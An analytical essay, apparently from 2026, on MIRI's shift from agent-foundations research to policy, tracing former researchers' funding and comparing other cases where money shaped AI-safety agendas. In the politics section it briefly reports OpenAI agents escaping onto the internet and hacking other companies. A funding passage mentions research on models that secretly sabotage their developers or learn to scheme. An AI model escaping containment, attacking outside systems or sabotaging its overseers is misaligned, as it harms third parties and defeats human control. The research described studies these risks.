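The first premise looks much stronger now than when Bourgon wrote. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. By late 2026 some forecasters were predicting much shorter timelines. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. The main new evidence was a study by the evaluator METR on how much AI was automating research at Anthropic. Jurkovic cites an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as was projected for March 2027 in *AI 2027*, a well-known and very aggressive scenario.

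According to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, expects an AI able to match the research staff of an AI company sometime in 2027. These forecasters share much of MIRI's outlook, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Their forecast could also be several years too early and the timelines of MIRI's researchers would still look too long, since the median answer in the 2023 poll pointed to 2032.

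### Mathematics at machine speed

The same progress has weakened the second premise. MIRI assumed that faster AI progress would leave less time for research, which people would still do at human speed. But AI now proves major theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

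The programme's chance of finishing in time depends mostly on how much of the work consists of proving things. If AI could do the whole of a 20-year programme ten times faster, the programme would take 2 years. With an even chance of AI arriving within 2 years, it would have an even chance of being in time, which is better than the 21% it had at human speed on the 2023 forecast. But if half of the 20 years goes on deciding what to prove, and AI cannot speed up that half, the programme would take 11 years and have about a 2% chance.

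Proving theorems may be the smaller part of the work in agent foundations. Garrabrant and colleagues needed the idea of a market that no trader can exploit before they had a theorem about logical induction to prove. In decision theory, researchers still don't agree on how to define what would happen if an agent acted differently, and a machine that proves theorems can't help until somebody proposes a definition.

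Models have not shown much skill at this kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from luck. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it. Ranking proposals differs from inventing definitions, and the human figure suggests that experts often disagree too. Still, neither result suggests that models' taste in research has improved along with their ability to prove theorems.

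This changes why mathematicians like Garrabrant and Demski are valuable compared with 2024. If proofs are now easy to get, the programme is mainly short of people who can pose the right problems. MIRI's leaders can hardly be blamed for not planning on this in June 2024, but "too slow" is now a much less convincing reason not to do such work. An AI with the judgment to pose the right problems as well might be very close to the kind of AI the deadline refers to.

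### The politics since 2023

For a while, the third premise looked mistaken. The podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how existential risk dominated discussion of AI for a time, and more than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause, but then people moved on. They started using AI for work and school and to plan birthday parties.

The subject returned in 2026, largely because of what AI systems did. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain were also seeking a ban. Later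 in September, several heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models, and the campaigner Mark Brakel responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026).

Bourgon had allowed for something like this in January 2024, when he wrote that even if policymakers would not listen yet, MIRI could lay groundwork for a time when they were more alarmed, for instance after a major disaster short of extinction. MIRI's leaders deserve credit for having a draft treaty ready when the alarm came. But that timing also means that the public's friendly reaction in 2023 mattered less than they thought. MIRI itself wrote in autumn 2026 that the danger had "only recently" become known in the policy world.

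Most governments are also asking for much less than a halt. The American bill has not become law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but the "Manchester Compact" he proposed covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could comply and keep building more capable systems. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in September's United Nations speeches but wanted practical solutions. Not everyone who dislikes AI shares the fear of extinction, either. At a book talk by a left-wing critic of the technology industry, the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why the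 two kinds of protester had so little to do with each other.

The biggest problem for MIRI's current strategy is the one it raised against research, that there is too little time. If an international halt takes five years to negotiate and bring into force, it had a 68% chance of being in time on the 2023 forecast, but it has an 18% chance if AI is as likely as not to arrive within two years. Jurkovic similarly argued that most non-technical people working on AI safety were pursuing plans that would produce results too late. Jurkovic thought technical groundwork for a pause was still worth doing, which is close to what MIRI's governance team does. The recommendations for everyone else, which did not include an international treaty, were to press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, lobby California for a law or an executive order, and turn to Washington if there was an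 incident about ten times worse than those of the summer.

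## What did the agent-foundations researchers do after leaving MIRI?

MIRI had plenty of money when it parted with its Agent Foundations team, but the researchers lost their salaries suddenly and not by choice. What they did next is therefore some evidence of whether researchers change subjects when funding shifts. Those whose later work is public mostly kept to their subject, but they are very few. Demski has described both his research and his funding. Sam Eisenstat's grant and main paper are public, as is one later paper by Garrabrant.

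### Demski's search for money

In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a reader asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat". Demski had spent part of the first half of the year applying for grants and looking for jobs. By August he had neither a grant nor a job, and for the sake of his sanity he decided to mostly stop worrying about it and get back to research.

Demski also opened a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly amount. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. The highest tier was at first $50 a month. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that tier to make a salary, and urged him to offer much higher ones. He added a $500 tier, and somebody promptly signed up. Another commenter suggested Manifund, where people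 describe projects and donors choose which to fund, because American donors could then deduct their gifts from their taxes.

Demski eventually found money, partly through Manifund. In *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, he wrote that during 2025 he had obtained grants and donations to cover 2025 and 2026, and he asked for funding for 2027. He did not say how much he had received, but mentioned that he could support himself for longer than the grants covered. His case is therefore only a mild test of how losing an income affects a researcher, because he never seems to have had to choose for long between his subject and paying his rent.

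He kept working on tiling, hoping to find conditions under which AI systems would preserve whatever makes them safe and to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI.

He wrote his first paper after leaving, *Understanding Trust*, for ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He drafted it in 2024 and finished it with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, two of the four people he mentored in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, which brings volunteers together for research projects. *Understanding Trust* treats an agent's changes to its own code as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows exactly.

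Demski's *Communication & Trust*, written for the following year's conference, dropped this assumption. In the paper, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent has to estimate. For example, a robot that could damage its own computer by driving over rough ground has a version of the same problem as a robot that edits its code, because both have to consider what sort of agent will be making decisions afterwards. This is closer to a real machine's situation, but Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

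### Eisenstat and Garrabrant

By the end of 2025, Demski was most hopeful about the work of a former colleague, Eisenstat, who had developed a theory of how a mind forms concepts, which he called condensation. In *Condensation*, a November 2025 review, Demski compares it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about how to encode information when you have to encode all of it. If you compress an encyclopedia into the shortest possible file, you save space, but you may have to unpack the whole file to look up one date.

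Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces. According to Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, this lets you answer a typical question by retrieving only a few of them. For instance, a record of the day's weather would help answer both whether the streets were wet and whether the picnic went ahead, so it is worth storing once, as its own piece. Eisenstat proposes that concepts are pieces of this kind.

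One obvious worry is that people could divide up the world in many ways. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural*, by another writer, notes that the division often seems arbitrary because it depends on the hypotheses and assumptions a learner starts with. A theory that showed which divisions are good would help with the problem of the diamond machine, which has to recognise diamond even after its picture of matter has changed. Demski hopes to define agency, alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) in a way that survives such changes. MIRI's 2014 agenda therefore already included the subject, although the mathematics is new. Demski wrote his follow-up after conversations with Eisenstat, so the two evidently still exchange ideas without a common employer.

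Eisenstat received the largest known grant of anyone who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, to be paid half through MIRI and half through another charity, Ashgro. MIRI's half, just under $300,000, probably explains the restricted fund of $193,000 in its 2025 accounts.

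Two of MIRI's leaders, Bourgon and Soares, also had some say in the grant. Twelve evaluators, divided among three panels, estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, chose how far to rely on each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. Bourgon and Soares sat on the six-member main panel, which recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's grant. The fund published only each panel's total, so we can't tell whether either of them supported it. If they did, they may have thought the work deserved funding even if MIRI shouldn't spend its own time on it.

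Much less is known about Garrabrant. In December 2024 he, Eisenstat and four co-authors published *Factored Space Models*, which continues his work on finite factored sets. It describes cause and effect among variables at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the objects in it. The paper came out only five months after the team left MIRI, so they probably did much of the work there. That makes it weak evidence of what Garrabrant chose to do after he lost his salary. There seems to be no public account of who has paid for his research since.

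### The attempt at a common home

The team might have stayed together in another organisation. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter at first thought the separation was a very bad move and wrote an open letter against it, but decided not to publish it after talking to the researchers. The commenter now thought the team would be healthier in its own organisation, where it could raise money independently and set its own agenda, "rather than being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work".

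The commenter spent several weeks helping the researchers look for a fiscal sponsor and advising them on how to set up an organisation, but the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Another commenter thought they shouldn't try to agree on an agenda, and would do better with an umbrella organisation that handled the paperwork and let each of them follow their own ideas. MIRI had considered a similar arrangement and rejected it.

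The former team members do not seem to have formed an organisation together. The nearest thing to one is probably the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants for it in 2025, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. Together, they would pay for slightly more than one researcher for a year at MIRI's rough cost of $220,000 for a full-time position. The fund's list does not show whether any of the money was for people who had left MIRI.

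The fund's recommendations for AFFINE and Eisenstat's programme total $837,000, close to the estimated $0.9 million a year that the whole team had cost MIRI. So the fund was willing to pay for this kind of research, but it put most of the money into one person's programme rather than a joint organisation.

Another reader of the newsletter had expected independence to make fundraising easier, because funders who disliked MIRI's politics could now support the research separately. That may still happen, but the largest known supporter of the team's former members is a fund that also supports MIRI.

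By mid-2026 AFFINE had run a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people interested in alignment. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors, and Demski had publicly endorsed what appears to be the same programme on Manifund. In its account of the seminar, AFFINE argues that researchers still lack a satisfactory statement of the alignment problem. It says newcomers are drawn to smaller problems they can finish in a few months because funders and colleagues reward results they can recognise quickly.

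AFFINE was looking for money, so it had an interest in finding such a gap. But even at its own seminar, when the organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced, the participants tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. A month later, participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10, which suggests they enjoyed it but is little evidence of whether it will lead to better research.

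The organisation still had only three core members. In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, they asked for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar, planned for January. They also wanted to start a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that would support several research organisations. The hub might be the home the team lacked in 2024, but the founders would first have to raise much more money.

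### Who pays for agent foundations now

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is the clearest source on who funds this research. The table shows the recipients most closely connected to the research.

| Recipient | Description | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Theory of concepts | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 |
| AFFINE | Two grants, for technical research and algorithm design | $244,000 |
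| David Lorell | Natural abstractions | $230,000 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics, only partly related to agents | $220,000 |
| James Payor | Research led by a former MIRI researcher | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | Kosoy's research programme | $140,000 |

These add up to about $1.9 million, or 5.5% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended in that round. The fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI itself. What counts as agent foundations is partly a matter of judgment, and leaving out the Topos Institute would lower the total to under $1.7 million.

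This kind of work does get funded, but much of the publicly known money comes from Tallinn alone. If he lost interest, several of these researchers would lose funding at once. Having a single donor also makes it harder to tell whether researchers stay with a subject out of conviction, since everyone on the list had found someone willing to pay for it.

There were a few other possible sources of funding. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had been supporting research on infra-Bayesianism, was separating this work from its other projects in the summer the team left MIRI. It was "very excited" about new money for mathematical work on AI from ARIA, a British government research agency. Training programmes also help keep the field going. In 2026 Demski mentored at MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000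 for MATS and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, but both programmes cover many other topics, so only part of this money supports agent foundations.

The number of people is also small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a yearly survey of AI safety research, estimates that the topic has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time, including Eisenstat. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads another group called Dovetail. According to *Agent Foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, Dovetail wants to use mathematics to understand what AI agents are and so help people create powerful AI safely.

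### The same subject, done more openly

Demski changed his methods much more than his subject. At MIRI he worked partly in secret, which left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he wanted to write more publicly and open his research calls to others. He has largely done so. The weekly meetings he began with his mentees have continued, and anyone can ask to join. In November 2025 he published a post every day at Inkhaven, a writing residency, which he found both exhausting and a big success. He also recorded most of the meetings, but he hates listening to himself and had put only two of the videos online by January 2026.

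Demski gave his reasons for this openness in August 2024, before he had a grant, and they were about what secrecy had done to the research, not about funders needing to see work to judge it. Funding did affect how he spent his time in smaller ways. For example, he wrote his January update mainly because Manifund nudged him for one.

In the same month he published some ideas closer to machine learning, and someone was already interested in testing them experimentally. His main plan for 2026 was still the theory of concepts, which is about as abstract as anything he did at MIRI, although the ideas closer to machine learning might be the start of a drift towards what donors prefer.

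Demski also uses AI more than he could have in 2024, when speeding up safety research with it was still only an interest of his. AFFINE quotes him as saying that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could now keep going and keep making progress. AFFINE's organisers found a later model, Claude Fable, much better still at technical mathematics. Better tools are enough to explain this change in his methods, so it need not have come from losing his salary.

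The record probably overstates how many of the researchers stayed in agent foundations, because MIRI never published a full list of who left in June 2024, and people who stay in a field are much easier to follow than people who leave it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, worked on logical induction and joined MIRI full time in June 2017 to study the foundations of rational agency. He later co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology for choosing the genes of future children. If he was still on the team when it left MIRI, he is a clear example of a departing researcher who changed subject. His new subject, human enhancement, was what Soares and Yudkowsky had hoped somebody would work on.

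Gillen, who worked on a different team at MIRI, now does research he calls "vaguely agent foundations". Including him would make the subject look more attractive to former MIRI staff, but he did not lose his job in the same decision. Among those who did, Demski is the only one whose work and income we can follow for two years. A former colleague who took an ordinary programming job in July 2024 would not appear in any of these grant lists, papers or posts.

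## How do agenda changes driven by money compare?

Sudden losses of money have stopped or slowed alignment research, but there is much less evidence that they have led researchers to change subjects. Funders probably influence topics more by announcing what they will pay for, and even then it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics. Like MIRI, the Future of Life Institute turned towards politics while it had plenty of money, but it did so after a very large gift from a donor who disliked the new direction.

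### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, financed mostly by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety in 2022. It started in February and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). It set aside about $30 million for AI safety. On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the people running the fund resigned and warned grantees that it would probably not pay the grants it had promised.

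*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes how the collapse affected Korbinian Kettnaker, who had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. He was counting on a $158,000 grant that the fund had approved but not yet paid. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He found none, put his place on hold and left the next day. The loss of funding clearly ended his work, in less than three months, but he dropped out rather than switching to a topic that another funder liked better.

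Grantees who already had their money might have to give it back, because under American law a bankrupt company may be able to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. Some grantees also felt that the money belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a largely theoretical research nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had received $1.25 million from FTX earlier that year. ARC (2022) said it intended to return the full amount, for moral reasons if not legal ones.

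ARC kept working on theory afterwards. In 2024 its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published work on estimating the chance that a model will produce an output too rare to find by sampling. But ARC could apparently afford to give the money back, so it is a poor guide to what happened to weaker organisations.

The collapse also affected people who had never applied to FTX. Open Philanthropy announced that it would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants, which aim to improve humanity's long-run future and included its grants on AI risk. It paused most new longtermist commitments in November. Karnofsky (2023) ended the pause on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. More projects were now competing for Open Philanthropy's money, so it expected to fund a smaller share of them and to give some less than it would have before.

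Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who worked on its longtermist subjects, if their money had never arrived or they wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Some alignment researchers probably replaced their grants this way, so the field lost less than the $30 million.

If the collapse changed what people studied, it most likely did so by making them more dependent on Open Philanthropy, whose advisers had been sceptical of agent foundations since 2016. A researcher choosing between two projects in early 2023 had a new reason to pick the one Open Philanthropy would prefer. This is only an inference. Changes of topic were probably more common than the public record suggests, because a researcher who quietly proposes a different project is harder to identify than a student who leaves Cambridge because nobody pays the fees.

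MIRI's leaders started turning to policy that same winter, just after their largest past funder had become harder to please. But MIRI had more than four years of reserves, so they had less reason than most organizations to worry about that.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

At OpenAI the scarce resource was computing power. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team worked on prosaic alignment and planned to build an AI that could do much of the alignment research itself.

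The team's best-known experiment, published that December, tested whether a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger model. The researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label a set of examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 generally did better than the weaker model, but not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. A mathematician who loses a grant can carry on for a while with pen and paper, as Demski did, but a team that trains large models can't because the work takes a lot of computing power.

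Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, moving its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote on Twitter that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made the research harder and harder. The journalist Jeremy Kahn then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%.

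This is good evidence that the shortage slowed the research, but weaker evidence that it ended the team. OpenAI had plenty of computing power, and its leaders chose to use it for other things. Leike also wrote that he had long disagreed with them about the company's priorities. If the leaders thought this research was less urgent than new products, that could explain both the refusals and the decision to dissolve the team.

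There had also been a struggle over who ran the company. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was back within days. A team co-led by Sutskever might not have lasted long, no matter how many chips it had.

Losing resources led Leike to change employers. He joined Anthropic before the end of May and kept working on much the same problems, including how to automate alignment research. Like Demski, he had skills and a reputation that were worth most in the field he already knew, but he found a company willing to pay for that work almost immediately, which Demski did not.

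### Calls for proposals on chosen topics

A funder can influence what researchers work on without cutting anyone's funding, by publishing a list of topics it will pay for. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. That was about twenty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year for agent foundations and closely related research.

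Open Philanthropy marked eight research areas as favorites, seven of which mainly involve experiments on language models like those already in use. For example, one group of researchers might play a model secretly trying to sabotage its developers' work, while another group tries to catch it. Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar for three other areas, and encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those three. It admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well, and did not present it as a ranking by importance.

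Agent foundations was eligible, but only as part of "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", one of the three discouraged areas. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists the nature of agency among the topics Open Philanthropy might support. One example is which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, a question close to the tiling problem. The guide also cites Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, on how to identify agents.

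Open Philanthropy said it set the high bar because such topics had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability". It also doubted that it had the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones, and it wanted applicants to connect their work to experiments wherever possible. Its advisers had much the same doubts in 2016, so nine years of further work, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, had not changed the funder's mind.

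Open Philanthropy was willing to fund other kinds of mathematical theory, provided they were about systems like current language models rather than reasoners in general. It wanted theoretical research on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a training method to one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Such research might show how likely a model is to learn to scheme against its developers. Applicants had to check their claims against real neural networks. One of the eight favorites, estimating rare misbehaviour, was also partly theoretical and was the subject of Wu and Hilton's work at ARC.

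The call also shows that short timelines did not lead every organisation to MIRI's conclusion. Open Philanthropy noted that many AI researchers expected human-level AI within a decade and that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but it still thought there might be enough time for such research to make a difference.

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. This call was more open to theory. Its headings included computational complexity, game theory and learning theory, partly because the institute wanted to attract academics who had never worked on AI safety. Agent foundations had no heading of its own. Someone like Kosoy, whose work draws on learning theory, could have applied under that heading with little change, while someone like Demski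 would have had to change their research more to fit.

Neither call can have influenced MIRI's decision, because both came after the team had left. The calls are better evidence of what the researchers faced afterwards. Researchers responding to a list of topics mostly benefit from small adjustments, such as adding an experiment or describing the same mathematics in terms of neural networks.

It is hard to know how many researchers change topics because of such calls. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen many researchers switch into safety research over the previous few years. But some grant winners would have worked on the listed topic anyway, and some of the others may return to their old subject when the money runs out. To measure the effect, we would need to know what possible applicants had been working on, including those who never applied.

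### What it costs to move a scientist

The economist Kyle Myers had data of this kind from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The NIH lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also publishes calls for research on particular topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used scientists' responses to these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of their work.

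The estimate depends on a model of who applies. Roughly, a scientist applies if

(chance of winning) × (value of the grant) > (cost of applying) + (cost of moving to the topic).

We can't directly measure how hard it is for scientists to change subject, but we can infer it from the grants they apply for. Suppose that scientists are as likely to apply for a large grant far from their subject as for a small one close to it. The difference in expected money is then roughly what it takes to make up for the extra distance. But a larger grant also attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so doubling a grant does not double what a scientist can expect to receive from applying. Myers's model allowed for this by assuming that scientists take one another's likely decisions into account.

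The clearest figure comes from the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a qualitatively small change, took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies initial funding of about $330,000 a year. Myers's summary in the published version gives no figure, saying that a marginal change of topic takes "a substantial amount of funding". The exact number probably matters less than the finding that scientists are reluctant to make even a small change of topic.

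Despite this reluctance, targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because Myers also found that the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

One likely reason for the reluctance is that people do worse work outside the field they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues found, across millions of papers and patents, that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, in nearly every field. Some of them may have moved because their earlier work was going badly, so the move may not explain the whole decline. Still, a scientist who turns down a generous grant on an unfamiliar subject may be making a good decision.

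If alignment researchers are anything like these scientists, it is unsurprising that Demski and Eisenstat kept working on the same subject after losing their salaries. It took an extra $1 million a year to shift one NIH scientist's research slightly, which is about what MIRI's whole Agent Foundations team had cost.

The comparison is loose, however. Many NIH scientists run laboratories, with equipment and trained staff that are useful for some topics and not others. A theorist has much less to leave behind. NIH scientists could also usually apply for an open grant in their own subject, so a call on another topic had to be more attractive. A modest grant might be enough to make a researcher with no salary and only two or three possible funders change topic substantially. Finally, Myers studied how people respond to offers of extra money, which tells us little about how they respond to losing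 their income.

The largest difference is that Myers studied individuals. An organisation can change its subject by parting with some people and hiring others, as MIRI did in 2024, without persuading any scientist to change theirs. High switching costs for individuals make organisations more likely to change this way, so an organisation's agenda may be much easier to change than its researchers' interests.

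### The Future of Life Institute's windfall

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the closest parallel to MIRI. It is an American nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on dangers from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, Elon Musk paid for its programme of academic grants on AI safety, which FLI describes as the first in the world. Like MIRI, it later put more of its effort into politics, and it wasn't short of money at the time.

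FLI had only $2.4 million at the start of 2021. That year, the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Vitalik Buterin a huge quantity of it without asking, so they could use his name in their marketing. Buterin sold what he could and split the rest between FLI and another charity. FLI got about $500 million for its half. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) reports that he had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million, because so few people were buying.

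Other valuations are higher. In *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), an FLI spokesman put the gift at $665.8 million. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists revenue of $549.5 million for 2021, up from less than $500,000 the year before. By any of these figures, the gift was at least 200 times what FLI had owned.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved most of the money to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity or donor can recommend grants over time, and to other entities that manage assets. Its own accounts are therefore very misleading about how secure it was. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show total assets of $1.8 million at the end of 2023, less than a tenth of what MIRI had.

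#### What changed, and when

FLI's political work became prominent about two years after the gift. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It helped get rules on general-purpose models into the European Union's AI Act, and it spent $180,000 on lobbying the US Congress that year, as Bordelon reports.

Most of the growth in spending came later. The 2024 version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* gives a total of about $17 million, with 11% for media and outreach. The 2025 version gives $46.2 million, including $5.8 million for media and outreach. Outreach spending therefore tripled in a year, but its share of the budget hardly changed. In 2025 more than half of the budget still went to other charities as grants, and these totals do not separate research grants from advocacy grants.

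In February 2026 FLI began a campaign for AI regulation in the United States, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign could cost up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). That is more than MIRI spent in all of 2025.

#### The donor's objection

Buterin criticised the change publicly in March 2026, after raising it with FLI several times in private. When he made the gift, FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major risks, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning. He wrote that FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method. He worried that restrictions on AI would be easy to evade, and that the same thinking could lead to a ban on open-source AI and then to support for one "good-guy" company dominating the world. But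 he praised some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on AI with support from across the political spectrum.

According to Buterin, FLI justified the change by saying that AI was advancing rapidly and that somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets. The point about speed is close to MIRI's own explanation. FLI did not immediately respond to questions from CoinDesk, the news site that published Malwa's article. The closest thing to a reply is a general statement on its finances, where FLI describes the gift as unconditional and writes that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. If so, the change cannot be a case of a large donor getting what he wanted.

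#### Did the money change the direction?

FLI could have taken up politics without Buterin's gift. An open letter is cheap, and FLI's 2023 spending on lobbying Congress was less than a tenth of its assets before the gift. But it could not have paid for its 2025 budget or its national campaign without the gift. In 2024 it received only $85,000 from individual and new donors. The gift clearly made the larger scale possible, but its effect on FLI's direction is only an inference.

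The gift may have made FLI bolder, because an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars has little to fear from donors who dislike controversy. But FLI's best-known political work began within months of ChatGPT's release and in the same month as GPT-4's. MIRI turned to policy at the same time, with a small fraction of the money. It seems more likely that both organisations were responding to the same events than that their very different finances happened to push them the same way.

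They also shared a supporter, Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He is one of FLI's five directors and has donated to it. Bordelon reports that Tallinn said on a podcast in November 2023 that he had supported AI safety research for about a decade, but that it was increasingly clear the research was "not going to be there in time". Tallinn said he would therefore focus on regulation and educating lawmakers.

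Seven months after Tallinn's statement, MIRI gave nearly the same reason for parting with its Agent Foundations team. MIRI's leaders may have been trying to anticipate his wishes as a donor. But MIRI had already made policy its priority when he made the statement, so its leaders may have influenced him, or they and Tallinn may have drawn the same conclusion from the same events. Tallinn also said he would probably keep supporting research, and he did, through his fund's 2025 grants to Eisenstat and others.

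### MIRI and the other cases side by side

In the table, "inferred" means that the timing or the incentives suggest a link to money, but no direct evidence confirms it.

| Case | Resources | Timing | Who decided | Direction of change | Link to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund grantees | Lost promised grants, or returned money already paid | Immediate; Kettnaker left Cambridge within three months | Nobody chose the loss; grantees and other funders chose how to respond | Some work stopped; ARC continued with theory | Direct for Kettnaker; inferred for any change of topic |
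| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Reportedly received far less computing power than promised | Dissolved ten months after it began | OpenAI's leaders, after both team leaders resigned | Team split up; Leike continued the same subject at Anthropic | Direct for slower research, from Leike's account; inferred for the team's end |
| Calls for proposals | About $40 million from Open Philanthropy; £15 million at first from the Alignment Project | Before the research begins | Funders choose topics; researchers choose whether to apply | Towards experiments and theory about present AI; the British call is broader | Direct for which work gets paid for; inferred for how many people switch |
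| Future of Life Institute | Gained about $500 million | Prominent political work after about two years; much higher spending after four | Its board and staff, against the donor's preference | Towards political and cultural campaigning | Direct for scale; inferred for direction |
| MIRI | More than two years of reserves, but few new gifts | Policy became the priority in 2023; the team left in June 2024 | MIRI's senior leaders | From agent foundations to policy and communications | No shortage; any influence from hoped-for gifts is inferred |

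## What can one change without a funding shortage show?

When MIRI's leaders changed course, they had not lost a grant, as Kettnaker had, or run short of computing power, as the Superalignment team had. This one case refutes the claim that research agendas change only when money runs short, but it doesn't show how often money is the cause. Further evidence would be needed to show that MIRI's leaders acted for the reasons they gave.

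### What one counterexample can do

One exception disproves a claim about every agenda change. MIRI is an exception if "funding pressure" means a shortage at the time. If the term also covers the hope of future gifts, MIRI is an exception only if that hope made no difference, which outsiders can't be sure of.

MIRI's change is little help in estimating how often money causes agenda changes. Suppose money causes some fraction *p* of them, and you treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Your average estimate is then one half. If you picked one agenda change at random and found that money had not caused it, your average estimate should fall to one third. But MIRI wasn't picked at random, since people discuss it in this connection because it had savings. Anyone who looks for a well-funded group that changed direction will probably find one whether *p* is 10% or 90%, so finding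 one should leave the estimate about where it was.

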